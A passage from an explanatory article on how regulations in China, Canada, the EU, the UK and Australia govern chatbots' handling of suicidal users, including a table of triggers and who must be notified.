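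These codes regulate what a child may see. They could prevent a chatbot from making a crisis worse, but a company might also comply by stopping teenagers from talking about suicide at all. Australia's Privacy Act already permits some disclosures to prevent a serious threat to life, but the codes don't require them.

### Who must be told

| Place | Rule | Trigger | Who must be told about a suicidal user |
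|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures for companion services, in force since July 2026 | A user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm | The user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Canada | Bill C-34, in committee in December 2026 | A user expresses suicidal ideation or an intention to self-harm | Nobody, but the chatbot must direct the user to a human crisis service that is available at that moment |
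| European Union | Digital Services Act, Article 18 | A hosting service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Normally nobody, because suicide is not such a crime |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Illegal content, or content harmful to children, on a service the act covers | Nobody |
| Australia | eSafety's industry codes, with chatbot rules in force since March 2026 | A child could reach sexual, suicide or self-harm material | Nobody |
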